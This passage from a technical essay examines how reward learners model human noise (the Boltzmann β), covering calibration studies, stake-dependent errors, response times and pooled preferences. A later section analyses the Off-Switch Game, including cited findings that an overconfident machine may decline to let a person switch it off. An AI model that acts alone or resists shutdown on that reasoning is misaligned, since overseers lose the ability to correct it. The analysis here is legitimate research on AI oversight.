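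Finally, they ran a small study with seven people, each of whom gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The screen showed the points for each colour. They deliberately made demonstrations hard by running the game at six steps a second and having the agent keep sliding if the player pressed nothing. For comparisons, players had unlimited time and a count of the steps spent on each colour. The learner estimated β from four of the reward functions and then inferred the fifth.

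Calibration improved inference from demonstrations (p = 0.02) and helped most when the learner chose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001). It made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which players got nearly right anyway. The 35 trials came from only seven people, so they are not independent, and the p-values may overstate the evidence.

### Is it safer to guess high or low?

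In the simulations, overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. Ghosal and colleagues recommend erring on the low side when a good estimate isn't available, and they support this recommendation with three propositions.

The first claim is that if the person never errs, the true reward function is a maximum-likelihood estimate whatever β the learner assumes. This is too strong. Suppose the true weights on red and blue tiles are 0.8 and 0.6, and the person correctly picks a path with one more red tile than an otherwise identical alternative. At β = 1, the true weights give that choice a probability of 0.69, but weights of 1 and 0 give it 0.73. The proof does not account for other reward functions that may favour the chosen path more strongly. The true reward function does, however, give every errorless choice at least the probability it would have under random choice, no matter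 how low the assumed β.

The second proposition is that a higher assumed β makes the learner more confident. The proof compares only the two extremes, random and errorless choice, and confidence need not rise steadily between them.

The third is that when a person chooses against the true reward function, the likelihood of that choice under the function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. Suppose a person with a true β of 1 has two options that differ in reward by 1. She will pick the worse one 27 per cent of the time, but a learner that assumes β = 10 gives that choice a probability of 0.000045, so one ordinary mistake can be enough to rule out the true reward function. Assuming β = 0.1 is a milder error, because the learner only stays undecided for longer.

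The asymmetry depends on holding reward magnitudes fixed. In Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, every reward function, including the candidates, was a set of four weights scaled to length one. If the candidates had been free to vary in scale, the fitted rewards could have compensated for the error in β. The advice to guess β low is therefore good only for a learner whose rewards have a fixed magnitude.

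Even with the lengths fixed, underestimating β increased the squared error in the inferred weights, though it barely affected the reward that the learner earned. Ghosal and colleagues attribute this to reward functions that differ by a constant and lead to the same behaviour. Averaging over the posterior probably contributes too. If the posterior is split evenly between two weight vectors of length one at right angles, their average has a length of only 0.71. A learner that is uncertain about the weights therefore has a smaller average reward, which may still point to the best path but would be too small relative to a fixed penalty for asking a question.

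### From assigned points to a person's own values

Calibration sets the unit of reward to one point in the calibration task. Suppose the commuter plays a route-planning game and picks the better route 90 per cent of the time when it pays one point more. Her β is then ln 9, or about 2.2 per point. On the 20 real mornings, the fitted product of β and her reward for comfort was 1.73. Dividing by 2.2 shows that the bus is worth 0.79 points more to her than the train.

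This is correct only if she is as noisy about her own comfort as about the points in the game. She has reason to be noisier about her comfort. In the game she can read the payoffs off the screen, and her errors are slips of arithmetic or of the finger. On a real morning she has to guess how much standing in a crowded carriage will bother her. If this halves her β, the bus's advantage is 1.58 points, and her 20 choices are equally probable in both cases. A researcher who calibrated on a thousand games could measure her β of 2.2 in the game very precisely without learning whether it is half as large on a real morning.

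Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes people will adopt a reward function they are given, and they leave methods that don't need this assumption to future work. Their user study doesn't test the assumption, because the held-out reward function was also a set of points on the screen. Their simulations show one way the method can fail. The best-fitting β was much the same across reward functions for simulated people who were short-sighted, but it varied considerably for those who were optimistic. For them, a value measured on one task would be wrong for another, even though the person and the bias were the same.

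Any error in the estimate of β causes an error in the inferred stakes. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) first estimates the product of each person's β and cost weights, then estimates β separately and divides by it. Its error bound includes the proportional error in β multiplied by the size of the true difference, so the absolute error is largest for high-stakes hypotheses. If the estimate of β is off by 10 per cent, a difference of 1 shifts by about 0.1 and a difference of 100 by about 10.

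### Inferring β and the reward together

Without a calibration task, a learner can put a prior on β as well as on the reward and update both. For a single person, the priors then determine how the learner divides the fitted product between β and the reward scale. Suppose the learner knows that the commuter's product is 1.73, and its priors for β and the scale are bell curves on a logarithmic axis, each centred on 1. If the two priors are equally wide, the most probable value of each is 1.32. If the prior on the scale is three times as wide, the most probable values are 1.64 for the scale and 1.06 for β. Data from more mornings would determine the product more precisely but wouldn't change how the learner splits it, so the unit of reward would still depend on the priors.

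Joint inference achieves more when several people judge the same things and share one reward function. The data can then reveal differences in their β values, because a careful person's answers fit the common ranking better than a careless person's. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) estimates a coefficient for every crowdworker along with the rewards. Its algorithm alternates between updating the coefficients with the rewards held fixed and updating the rewards with the coefficients held fixed, because the likelihood depends on the product of the two and is hard to maximise in one step.

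On about 250,000 judgments of which of two faces is older, the method ordered 79.21 per cent of pairs correctly, against 79.01 per cent for the plain Bradley–Terry model. On a smaller set of judgments about how hard a passage is to read, the figures were 69.59 and 68.04 per cent. These percentages measure only whether the items are in the right order, so they don't show whether the reward differences are the right size.

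Shejole and colleagues fix the scale of the rewards by centring them on zero and dividing by their root-mean-square. The unit of reward is therefore the spread of the rewards in the data set. Suppose a train is worth 0, a bus 1 and a taxi 2. After scaling, the gap between bus and train is 1.22. If someone adds a helicopter worth 10 to the list, the gap falls to 0.25, and every β rises about fivefold to compensate, even though people's preferences between the bus and the train have not changed.

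### Letting β vary with the situation

A person may judge recipes well and computer code badly, but using one coefficient per person still assumes that they are equally reliable in every context. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) point out this limit in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*. They therefore make β a function of context, such as a person's age or other characteristics, and learn that function along with the reward.

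The function for β includes an unknown part, but it also needs a known part to set the scale of the rewards. Suppose β = 1 + γ × (years of experience), with γ unknown. If the researcher had written 2 instead of 1, the estimate of γ would double, every estimated reward would halve, and the predicted choices would stay the same. With the 1, one unit of reward is the difference between two options at which a person with no experience chooses the better one 73 per cent of the time.

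Estimating β also makes the reward estimates less certain. Liu, Lu and Sun derive confidence intervals that include this extra uncertainty, and in simulations their 95 per cent intervals contained the true value between 94.8 and 95.8 per cent of the time. The intervals don't account for the possibility that the part of the function the researcher assumed is wrong.

*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) lets β depend on the state of the environment, so the model can represent a driver who is reliable on an open road and erratic at a junction. It multiplies the cost of each state by that state's β before summing along a path. A junction with a cost of 10 and a β of 0.1 therefore has the same effect on behaviour as one with a cost of 1 and a β of 1. This ambiguity is more serious than the one created by a single unknown β, because it affects the relative costs of different states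 as well as the overall scale of the reward.

Lerner assumes several people who share one reward function but find different states difficult. If everyone finds the same state difficult, that difficulty would still look like a smaller penalty unless the model restricts how β can vary. Lerner recovered the right values for simulated agents in a small gridworld but did not run the planned tests with human players of a cooking game, so the evidence is still thin.

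### Lowering β for biased answers

Another way to vary β is to have a language model judge each answer. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, do this for cognitive biases such as the conjunction fallacy, in which people think it more likely that a woman is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. The judge estimates the probability $D$ that the chosen answer reflects a bias, and the learner sets

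$$\beta = \sigma\bigl(k(\theta - D)\bigr),$$

where θ is a threshold and $k$ controls how sharply β falls around it. In their larger experiment θ was 0.4 and $k$ was 30, so β is 0.95 when $D$ is 0.3 and 0.05 when $D$ is 0.5.

The experiments used multiple-choice questions written to provoke biases, 205 in one set and about 29,000 in the other. The annotators were simulated, and for each question they preferred the biased answer three times and the correct one once. The researchers trained a reward model on these labels and then used it to train a language model, Mistral 7B.

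| Correct to biased labels (larger set) | Correct answers with β = 1 | Correct answers with judged β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 1 to 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 1 to 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Before any of this training, the language model got 42.4 per cent right. On the smaller set, it scored 49.2 per cent with judged coefficients and about 10 per cent with a fixed β of 1. The score with judged coefficients was 8.3 points higher than the model's score on that set before this training, but with only 21 test questions the difference was not statistically significant.

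Fixing β at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 for every label did no better than fixing it at 1. This is because, when several labels concern the same pair of answers, the fitted reward favours the answer whose labels have the larger total β. If every label has the same β, three biased labels therefore outweigh one correct label. If each biased label has a β of 0.05 and the correct label has 0.95, the totals are 0.15 and 0.95, and the correct answer wins. When Horter and colleagues lowered β according to how much a question invited bias, ignoring which answer the annotator chose, accuracy fell back to 9.4 per cent, because both answers to a question then had the same β and it cancelled.

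The method therefore depends on how well the judge identifies bias. For the 21 types of bias that the judge identified more than 85 per cent of the time, accuracy rose by over 80 points. For the four types on which it did little better than chance, accuracy rose by one point at most. The questions also had correct answers that a judge can know, whereas preferences about a commute do not. Horter and colleagues themselves warn of paternalism when a language model overrules what people say they prefer.

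If β depends on the chosen answer, it also no longer measures noise. Suppose the correct answer is worth 2 more than the biased one, and β is 1 for choosing the correct answer and 0.1 for choosing the biased one. The formula then gives the two choices values of 0.88 and 0.45, which can't be their probabilities because they add up to 1.33. The formula can still weight labels, but it no longer describes how often a person would choose each answer, so the fitted rewards have no unit in terms of choice frequency.

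Assigning a low β to every label for a pair in order to discount them can also inflate the fitted reward difference. If 80 per cent of the labels favour one answer and each has β = 0.05, the best-fitting difference is 27.7, compared with 1.39 at β = 1. A practitioner who only wants to discount a label can leave β at 1 and multiply the label's log-likelihood by a small weight. This keeps the fitted difference for that pair at 1.39 and reduces the pair's influence on the rest of the reward model.

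### Response times and other signs of strength

The time a person takes to choose can provide information that the choice leaves out. In the drift-diffusion model from psychology, a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for one option, and a stronger preference makes the evidence build up faster. Suppose two commuters each take the bus 80 per cent of the time, but the second sets her thresholds twice as far out and accumulates evidence half as fast. She will take four times as long to decide, on average. Response times could therefore separate caution, reflected in the thresholds, from strength of preference, with the unit of reward set by how fast evidence accumulates relative to its noise.

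People also take longer when they read slowly or the text is long. *ResponseRank* therefore uses only the order of response times within groups of similar comparisons, usually those answered by the same person. If one annotator takes 2 and 4 seconds over two comparisons and another takes 10 and 20, the method treats the two pairs of times identically. Ratings need the same caution because people use a 0-to-100 scale differently, as *PEBS* (2026) notes.

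Within each group, the method ranks the comparisons from fastest to slowest. Let $s_j$ be the predicted reward difference between the preferred and the rejected option in the $j$-th comparison of the ranking. The probability of the whole ranking is

$$\prod_j \frac{e^{s_j}}{1 + \sum_{i \ge j} e^{s_i}}.$$

The 1 in the denominator represents an imaginary comparison of strength zero, ranked last, which pushes the model to predict a positive difference for each observed preference. With only one comparison in the group, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

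Suppose a group has two comparisons, and the model predicts a difference of 2 for the faster answer and 1 for the slower. The ranking then has a probability of 0.49. If the two predictions are swapped, the probability falls to 0.22. The ordinary Bradley–Terry likelihood is the same in both cases, since it depends only on the two choices.

In synthetic data with simulated response times, *ResponseRank* matched the ordinary model's accuracy using 61 to 83 per cent as much data. Shuffling the response times made its results notably worse, so the gain came from the timing. Putting everyone in a single group removed most of the advantage. Another method, which predicted reward differences directly from the times without allowing for differences in speed between groups, did worse than a model that ignored the times.

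Real response times did not help on MultiPref, a data set in which 227 crowdworkers compared answers from language models. This may be because the workers also had to rate the strength of each preference and justify it, which lengthened the recorded times. Asking people whether a preference was slight or clear raised the score on a separate benchmark by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Using agreement among the four annotators who judged each pair worked best, with a gain of 3.0 points. But agreement measures how widely people share a preference, and four people may all prefer the same answer only slightly.

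None of this determines the overall scale of the rewards. In the ranking formula, one unit is the reward difference at which a person chooses the higher-reward option 73 per cent of the time, but it is also the gap in strength at which the stronger preference gets the faster answer 73 per cent of the time. If response times are noisier than choices, a single unit cannot fit both, and the fitted rewards will be a compromise. *ResponseRank* introduces a measure of how well a learner recovers preference strength, which is the correlation between the absolute values of the true and predicted reward differences. Multiplying every predicted reward by ten leaves that correlation unchanged, so a learner with a perfect score would have the relative sizes of one person's preferences right, but β would still be unknown.

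## Whether people err less when more is at stake

A learner usually keeps the same value of β when the stakes change, however it arrived at that value. This assumes that the noise in a person's choices has a constant size in units of reward. Suppose someone picks the better of two options 60 per cent of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. If every payoff were 100 times as large, the odds with the same β would be $1.5^{100}$ to 1, and the chance of an error would fall from 40 per cent to about 2 in $10^{18}$.

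There is old evidence that people err less as the gap between two options widens. *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (Khaw, Li and Woodford, 2021) reproduces the choices of one subject from a 1951 experiment by Mosteller and Nogee. The subject could pay five cents for an even chance of a prize, and accepted more often as the prize grew, reaching about half the time at 10.7 cents. It is much less clear that people err less when all the payoffs grow in proportion. A learner that infers scale from errors depends on this, because a change of scale multiplies every payoff by the same factor.

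### A bonus worth a month's income

Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested the effect of very large payoffs on 1,236 students in Nairobi. A correct answer could earn 130 Kenyan shillings (about $1.30) in one condition and 13,000 shillings, more than the median student's monthly income, in the other. The questions were standard tests of reasoning. In the Wason selection task, a student sees four cards and has to turn over only those that could show whether a rule has been broken. In base-rate problems, the student works out how likely a disease is after a positive test. The cognitive reflection test has questions with a tempting wrong answer. The "intuitive" versions in the table put the same problem in a more familiar form.

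| Task | Correct with the small bonus | Change with the large bonus, in points | Largest rise within the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive reflection test | 38% | +9.9 | 18 |
| Base rates, intuitive | 25% | +7.5 | 18 |
| Wason task, intuitive | 59% | +2.8 | 14 |
| Base rates, abstract | 11% | −2.7 | 4 |
| Wason task, abstract | 19% | −4.8 | 3 |

Only the improvement on the cognitive reflection test was statistically significant. In a sixth task, an irrelevant number influenced the students' estimates as much with the large bonus as with the small one. The students tried harder for the large bonus, taking 39 per cent longer to answer, but an extra minute on a question was associated with only about one percentage point more accuracy.

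Results from the intuitive Wason task are far from what a constant β predicts. Four cards allow 16 possible selections, of which one earns the bonus. If the Boltzmann rule applies and the other 15 selections are worth nothing, 59 per cent accuracy with the small bonus implies that β times the value of that bonus is 3.07. A bonus worth 100 times as much should then reduce the chance of an error to about $10^{-132}$. Even if the students valued the large bonus only ten times as much as the small one, the chance would be less than one in a trillion. With the large bonus, about 38 per cent of answers were still wrong. A learner that held β fixed and inferred the value of the bonus from these answers would estimate that the large bonus, a month's income, was worth 4 per cent more than the small one, $1.30. At the top of the confidence interval, the estimate would be about a fifth more.

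One defence of the Boltzmann rule is that these students were mistaken about which answer would pay. On the cognitive reflection test, about half of all answers were the tempting wrong one and 39 per cent were correct, which no positive β can produce if people know the payoffs. The students also rated their confidence on that test at 6.2 out of 7, and someone who firmly believes a wrong answer has no reason to abandon it when the bonus rises. The results therefore don't refute the idea that people choose more consistently, given their beliefs, when more is at stake. But a reward learner usually can't observe those beliefs, and higher stakes need not make choices against a person's own interests rare when those choices come from firm mistakes.

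Enke and colleagues chose tasks known to mislead people, so the error rates they found are weak evidence of how often people err in general. To find out whether noise itself shrinks relative to the stakes, an experimenter has to give the same people the same choices repeatedly at several payoff sizes.

### Choosing by ratios

Khaw and colleagues did this with 20 students at Columbia University. In each of several hundred trials, a student chose between a sure amount and a 58 per cent chance of a larger amount. The sure amount took six values from $5.55 to $31.40, and the larger amount was one to four times the sure amount. The researchers avoided round numbers so that the students would judge the options by feel instead of doing the arithmetic.

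If β were constant and value were proportional to money, choices should have been much more consistent at the top of this range. A student who took a gamble 73 per cent of the time against a sure $5.55 should have taken the equivalent gamble 99.7 per cent of the time against a sure $31.40. Instead, the frequency of choosing the gamble depended mainly on the ratio of the prize to the sure amount, although the results for $31.40 deviated somewhat from this pattern. A single curve based on the ratio described the pooled data better than six separate curves, after adjustment for the number of parameters. When the researchers fitted each student separately, the single curve also predicted held-out choices far better.

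They explain this with a model borrowed from perception. A person represents an amount of money as a position on a logarithmic mental scale, with random error of the same size everywhere on it. For a prize $X$ and a sure amount $C$, the chance of taking the gamble is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln(X/C) - k}{\sqrt{2}\,\nu}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, ν is the imprecision of the mental scale, and $k$ depends on the chance of winning and the person's expectations about payoffs. Multiplying both amounts by 100 leaves $X/C$ unchanged, so it leaves the chance of an error unchanged too.

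The sure amounts in this experiment differed by less than a factor of six, and none was large. The result also concerns judgment and does not extend to every choice involving money. Khaw and colleagues don't expect anyone to choose $20 over $22 by mistake when both are certain, because people can compare the two numbers exactly.

How the experimenter asks also matters. In *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (Khaw, Li and Woodford, 2022), people stated how much they would pay for a gamble, and they offered a smaller share of its expected value as the prize grew. But the paper also reports that two other research teams replicated the finding that choices between a gamble and a sure amount depend on ratios. A learner that combined stated prices with choices could therefore get two different answers about how value grows with prize size, even for the same person.

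People may even judge less precisely when the stakes are unusually high. Netzer, Robson and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Perception*, show that a person with limited perceptual capacity does best to distinguish finely between rewards of typical size and only coarsely between extreme ones, since extreme rewards seldom decide a close choice. This result is theoretical, but it suggests that someone used to everyday purchases might judge a rare, very large decision less precisely.

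### Noise that grows with the range

Economists have built a similar idea directly into a choice rule. In *contextual utility*, which Wilcox (2008) proposes in *Stochastically More Risk Averse*, a person judges the difference between two gambles relative to the range of outcomes they could produce. The probability of choosing gamble $S$ over gamble $T$ is

$$P(S \text{ over } T) = H\!\left(\lambda\,\frac{V(S)-V(T)}{u(z_{\max})-u(z_{\min})}\right),$$

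where $V$ is the value of a gamble, $u$ is the value of a single outcome, $z_{\max}$ and $z_{\min}$ are the best and worst outcomes in the pair, $H$ is an S-shaped curve such as the logistic, and λ measures precision. Suppose value is proportional to money and someone chooses between a sure $4 and an even chance of $10 or nothing. The gamble is worth 1 more on average and the range is 10, so the person responds to a relative difference of 0.1. With $400 and $1,000 the difference is 100 and the range is 1,000, which gives 0.1 again.

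Wilcox arrived at this rule from a problem with measuring risk aversion. Economists want a higher risk-aversion parameter to mean that a person is more likely to choose the safer of two gambles with the same average payoff. This can fail in the usual models, which apply constant noise to differences in value. Utility has no natural zero or unit, so greater risk aversion does not by itself make the difference in value between two gambles larger. It does determine how ratios of differences compare, and dividing by the range turns each difference into such a ratio. In a well-known data set of repeated choices between gambles, the contextual model explained people's choices better than models with constant noise, and its advantage was clearer in predicting new choices.

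Bavard and Palminteri (2023), in *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning*, found that the range of payoffs can also affect what people remember about an option's value. Their 500 online participants learned by trial and error how many points abstract symbols were worth. In the main design, average payoffs ran from 14 to 50 points in narrow groups of symbols and from 14 to 86 in wide groups, so the gap between best and worst was twice as large in the wide groups. With a constant β, someone who had learned the payoffs and picked the better of two symbols 80 per cent of the time in a narrow group would do so 94 per cent of the time in a wide one. Among the first 50 participants, the width of the range had no detectable effect on accuracy (p = 0.48).

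Accuracy while people are still learning is a weak test, as Bavard and Palminteri point out, so they then asked participants to choose between symbols from different groups. A symbol that paid 50 points was more popular if it had been the best in a narrow group than if it had been the middle one in a wide group. This fits a model in which people store each payoff as its position within the group's range:

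$$\frac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}.$$

On this measure, 50 points is 1 in the narrow group and 0.5 in the wide one. The model predicted the later choices much better than one in which people store the actual points. But the rescaling was incomplete. Participants still chose the 86-point symbols more often than the best symbols from the narrow groups, though the difference was smaller than it would be if people stored the actual points. They also gave middle symbols a value close to that of the lowest symbol in the group, unless the experimenters had made the best symbol unavailable often enough for people to choose the middle one.

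In Wilcox's rule, the range affects only the noise in a choice, so a reward learner that knows the range can allow for it. But if the range affects the stored values, a learner that treats the later choices as evidence of the symbols' true values will infer that one of two equally valuable symbols is worth more than the other, so it will get the shape of the reward wrong as well as the scale.

### When higher stakes do improve choices

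In some studies, people do choose better when more money is at stake. One example is the cognitive reflection test. Enke and colleagues suggest that effort helps on this test because a person only has to resist a tempting answer and check it. They also list several earlier experiments in which higher stakes brought players of strategic games closer to the choices game theory predicts. Thinking longer seems to help when people know how to find the better option but stop before they do.

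In Belzil and Jagelka's (2024) model, errors result from limited effort, which depends partly on the task. They estimate that ignoring this on a complex but common type of task would bias the median person's measured risk aversion by 50 per cent.

If people concentrate harder when more is at stake, β rises with the stakes, and errors fall faster than a model with constant β predicts. If β doubles for important decisions, a learner that keeps it fixed will infer reward differences that are twice too large for those decisions. Noise that grows with the range instead makes the learner underestimate reward differences in important decisions. Both effects may occur at once, in proportions that differ between tasks, so a single adjustment to β can't correct for them.

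### What a fixed β infers

Suppose a person chooses between two snacks worth about $1 and $2 to her, and between two used motorcycles worth about $1,000 and $2,000. She sometimes misjudges these values, so she picks the better item 90 per cent of the time in both cases. A learner with β = 1 infers a reward difference of 2.2 for each pair. It would then accept a 90 per cent chance of giving her the worse motorcycle in exchange for replacing the worse snack with the better one. On average, that trade costs her $900 and gains her $1.

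Letting the learner see her choose between snacks and motorcycles doesn't solve this. If her choices depend on ratios, with a logistic curve on the logarithm of value, her chance of choosing an item worth $a$ over one worth $b$ is

$$\frac{a^{k}}{a^{k}+b^{k}}, \qquad k = \frac{\ln 9}{\ln 2} \approx 3.17.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model with a reward of $k$ times the logarithm of the item's value. The learner gives the four items rewards of 0, 2.2, 21.9 and 24.1. These predict every choice correctly, so no test of how well the model fits the choices would reveal that it has learned the logarithm of value instead of value itself. The error matters when the learner acts under uncertainty, because it will average logarithms. It would give her an item worth $50 (a reward of 12.4) over an even chance of the cheap snack or the better motorcycle (an average reward of 12.0), although that gamble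 is worth about $1,000 on average.

Noise may also grow more slowly than the stakes. Suppose its size in reward units is proportional to the stakes raised to a power $a$, so that $a = 0$ gives the usual constant β and $a = 1$ gives noise proportional to the range. The table assumes a scaled difference of 1 at a scale of 1. The third column shows the difference in stakes that a learner would infer from a true thousandfold difference if it wrongly assumed constant noise. The last column uses the commuter's 20 mornings to compare how much two scales with equal prior probability contribute to the mixture under that row's noise model.

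| Growth of noise with the stakes | Chance of error at 100 times the stakes | Apparent size of a 1,000-fold difference | Contribution of scale 100 ÷ scale 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None ($a = 0$) | $4 \times 10^{-44}$ | 1,000-fold | $5 \times 10^{-125}$ |
| Square root ($a = 0.5$) | 0.0045% | 32-fold | $1 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Proportional ($a = 1$) | 27% | none | 100 |

As long as $a$ is below 1, one contrary choice is still enough to limit the contribution of large scales. At $a = 1$ it no longer is, because every scale gives the commuter's three train rides the same probability. The posterior over scales is then the same as the prior, and a larger scale counts for more just because it is larger. Skalse and Abate proved that a continuous choice rule that ignores scale must also ignore the reward. Their theorem does not rule this case out, because dividing by the range is discontinuous where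 all the options have the same value and the range is zero.

When noise is proportional to the range of rewards in a choice set, the consistency of someone's choices between two options reflects how far apart those options are relative to that range, not how much the set matters. Suppose the commuter's 85 per cent preference for the bus comes from such a rule, with the bus worth 1 and the train 0. Adding a very long walk worth −9 raises the range from 1 to 10. If the rule extends to three options, the scaled difference between bus and train then falls from 1.73 to 0.17, and she goes from taking the bus 5.7 times as often as the train to taking it 1.2 times as often. She likes the bus as much as before, but a learner with a fixed β would conclude that the difference in reward between bus and train had shrunk to a tenth of its former size.

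A practitioner can test whether the noise depends on the range of rewards without knowing the true rewards. The test is to add a very bad or very good option to a pair and check whether this changes how often people choose one of the original options relative to the other. Under Luce's choice axiom, this ratio should stay the same. If the two frequencies move closer together, the noise depends on the range, and the fitted scale depends on which options the experimenter included.

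### Deferring to a person who may err

The assumption about errors matters most when a machine has to decide whether to let a person overrule it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study a machine with a plan whose value $U$ to a person is uncertain. The machine can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off (which is worth zero), or propose the plan and let the person either allow it or switch the machine off. If π(U) is the probability that the person allows a plan worth $U$, the advantage of waiting over the machine's best alternative is

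$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0).$$

If the person never errs, she stops exactly the plans that would harm her. Waiting is therefore never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the machine assigns some probability to the plan being good and some to its being bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues next consider a Boltzmann-rational person, for whom $\pi(U) = 1/(1+e^{-\beta U})$. (Their parameter is the inverse of β, so a value of zero means errorless choice.) They describe her as occasionally making the wrong decision in "unimportant" situations, an assumption that the experiments above call into question.

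A simple case shows how much depends on it. Suppose the machine believes that its plan will gain $s$ with probability $q$ and otherwise lose $s$, where $q$ is at least one half. The person judges correctly with probability $h$, whether the plan is good or bad. Acting at once is worth $(2q-1)s$ on average and waiting is worth $(h+q-1)s$, so

$$\Delta = (h - q)\,s.$$

The machine should wait if it estimates that the person is more likely to be right than it is, so a machine that assumes constant noise defers most when the stakes are highest. With β = 1 and $s = 1$, the person's chance of being right, $h$, is 73 per cent, so a machine that gives its plan an 80 per cent chance of being right goes ahead without asking. At $s = 10$ it waits unless that chance is above 99.995 per cent. At $s = 100$ it acts alone only if it puts its chance of being wrong below 4 in $10^{44}$.

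If noise grows in proportion to the stakes, $h$ stays at 73 per cent, and the machine that is 80 per cent sure should act alone at every level of stakes. More generally, if all the possible values of $U$ and the person's noise grow by the same factor, Δ does too, so its sign doesn't change. Whether the machine defers then depends only on its uncertainty relative to the person's reliability.

A machine that wrongly assumes constant noise can do harm by deferring. Suppose it is 99 per cent sure of a plan with $s = 100$, and its confidence is justified. Waiting for someone who is right 73 per cent of the time is worth 72 on average, compared with 98 for acting at once. But if the machine is overconfident, and plans like this one turn out well only 60 per cent of the time, waiting is worth 33 and acting is worth 20. The person is then better off because the machine wrongly believes that people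 hardly ever err at high stakes, and so defers. Correcting its model of human error without also correcting its confidence would remove this protection, because the machine would act at once.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a machine should not always defer to a person. In their example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise concludes that a machine has less reason to let itself be switched off if it is too certain of what a person wants and knows that she is irrational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the person's rationality is limited, the machine will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain about her preferences. In the simple case above, a machine with $q = 1$ never waits for anyone who might err.

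The danger comes mainly from extrapolation. If the machine has records of people approving and rejecting many plans of a similar size, and of how those plans turned out, it can estimate $h$ directly without assuming how errors change with the stakes. If it has records only of small decisions, its estimate of $h$ for a much larger one depends almost entirely on the assumed noise curve. Very large decisions are rare, so the machine will usually have the least evidence about human error where a constant β gives the highest probability that people will be right.

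## When choices from several people are pooled

Developers of language models usually collect comparisons from hundreds or thousands of people and fit one Bradley–Terry model to all of them. Liu and colleagues point out that this model assumes everyone has the same preferences. If people want different things, the model can only treat their disagreement as noise. A small fitted difference in reward may then mean either that nobody cares much or that people care a great deal but disagree.

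### Sixty against forty

Suppose 100 people each compare two answers, A and B. Sixty prefer A, forty prefer B, and everyone always chooses the answer they prefer. At β = 1, the fitted reward difference is ln(60/40), or about 0.41, the same as for one person who picks A 60 per cent of the time.

Suppose that A is worth 1 more than B to each person in the majority, and B is worth 10 more than A to each person in the minority. (This assumes that rewards can be compared between people.) If A is chosen, the majority gains 60 in total and the minority loses 400, so the summed reward favours B by 340. The fitted reward still favours A by 0.41, and would even if the minority cared a thousand times as much, because their choices would be the same.

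Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give a more realistic example. A company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less, which slightly helps most users and badly hurts the few who depend on the information.

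Noisy choices do little to solve this, even though people who care more err less under the Boltzmann rule. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows this with an example in which 70 per cent of people gain 1 from an option, 30 per cent lose $M$, and everyone's noise is the same size. At $M = 3$ the average person loses 0.2, but 52.6 per cent of choices favour the option, so its fitted reward is positive. Raising $M$ to 1,000 only lowers that share to 51.2 per cent, because the minority already rejects the option 95 per cent of the time at $M = 3$.

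They also derive a general rule for rewards that are weighted sums of features, assuming that the feature differences between options follow a normal distribution. The pooled fit is then proportional to an average of people's own feature weights, with each person counted in proportion to the variance of their choices, so people who waver count more than people who are nearly certain.

As a person's preferences get stronger, their contribution to the fit levels off, because the discount eventually grows only as fast as the preference does. With one feature whose differences have a standard deviation of 1, someone with a feature weight of 10 contributes about 1.9 times as much as someone with a weight of 1, and a weight of 100 adds almost nothing more. People with very strong preferences therefore have roughly equal influence on the fit. Aouad and colleagues go too far in concluding that the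 fit ignores the most confident people in the limit.

Their remedy, the sign estimator, uses the majority's preference in each pair and ignores the size of the majority. It ranks options by average utility if people's deviations from the average are symmetric. In a test on simulated personas that did not assume symmetry, it reduced disagreement with the population's true preferences from 12 to 8 per cent. But in the 60/40 example the deviations are not symmetric, and the sign estimator also picks A.

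### The same share from different populations

Knowing β is enough to recover the size of a reward difference from the choice frequencies of a single Boltzmann-rational person, but not from those of a population, even if everyone in it has the same known β. In the table, β is 1 for everyone, and all three populations choose A 60 per cent of the time.

| Reward difference, A minus B | Share of choices for A | Average difference |
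|---|---|---|
| 0.41 for everyone | 60% | +0.41 |
| 1.77 for 70% of people, −5 for 30% | 60% | −0.26 |
| 1.79 for 70% of people, −50 for 30% | 60% | −13.7 |

A pooled model gives 0.41 for all three. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) state the general result that populations with different average utilities can produce identical choice shares unless the curve relating reward differences to choice probabilities is a straight line. Siththaranjan and colleagues had already proved a version for people who never err and whose utilities can be any size. In that setting, no deterministic method that learns from anonymous comparisons can always rank the options by average utility, even with unlimited data.

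Economists have the same difficulty with demand data. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024) note in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* that rescaling one consumer's utility function changes the population's average utility but none of that consumer's choices, so the average depends on assumptions about how different people's utilities compare. Their alternative uses the median amount of money that a change is worth to people. If each person in the majority would pay $1 to have A instead of B, and each person in the minority would pay $10 to have B instead of A, the mean favours B by $3.40 and the median favours A by $1. The median doesn't require comparing how strongly different people feel, but the minority's larger stake has no effect on it here.

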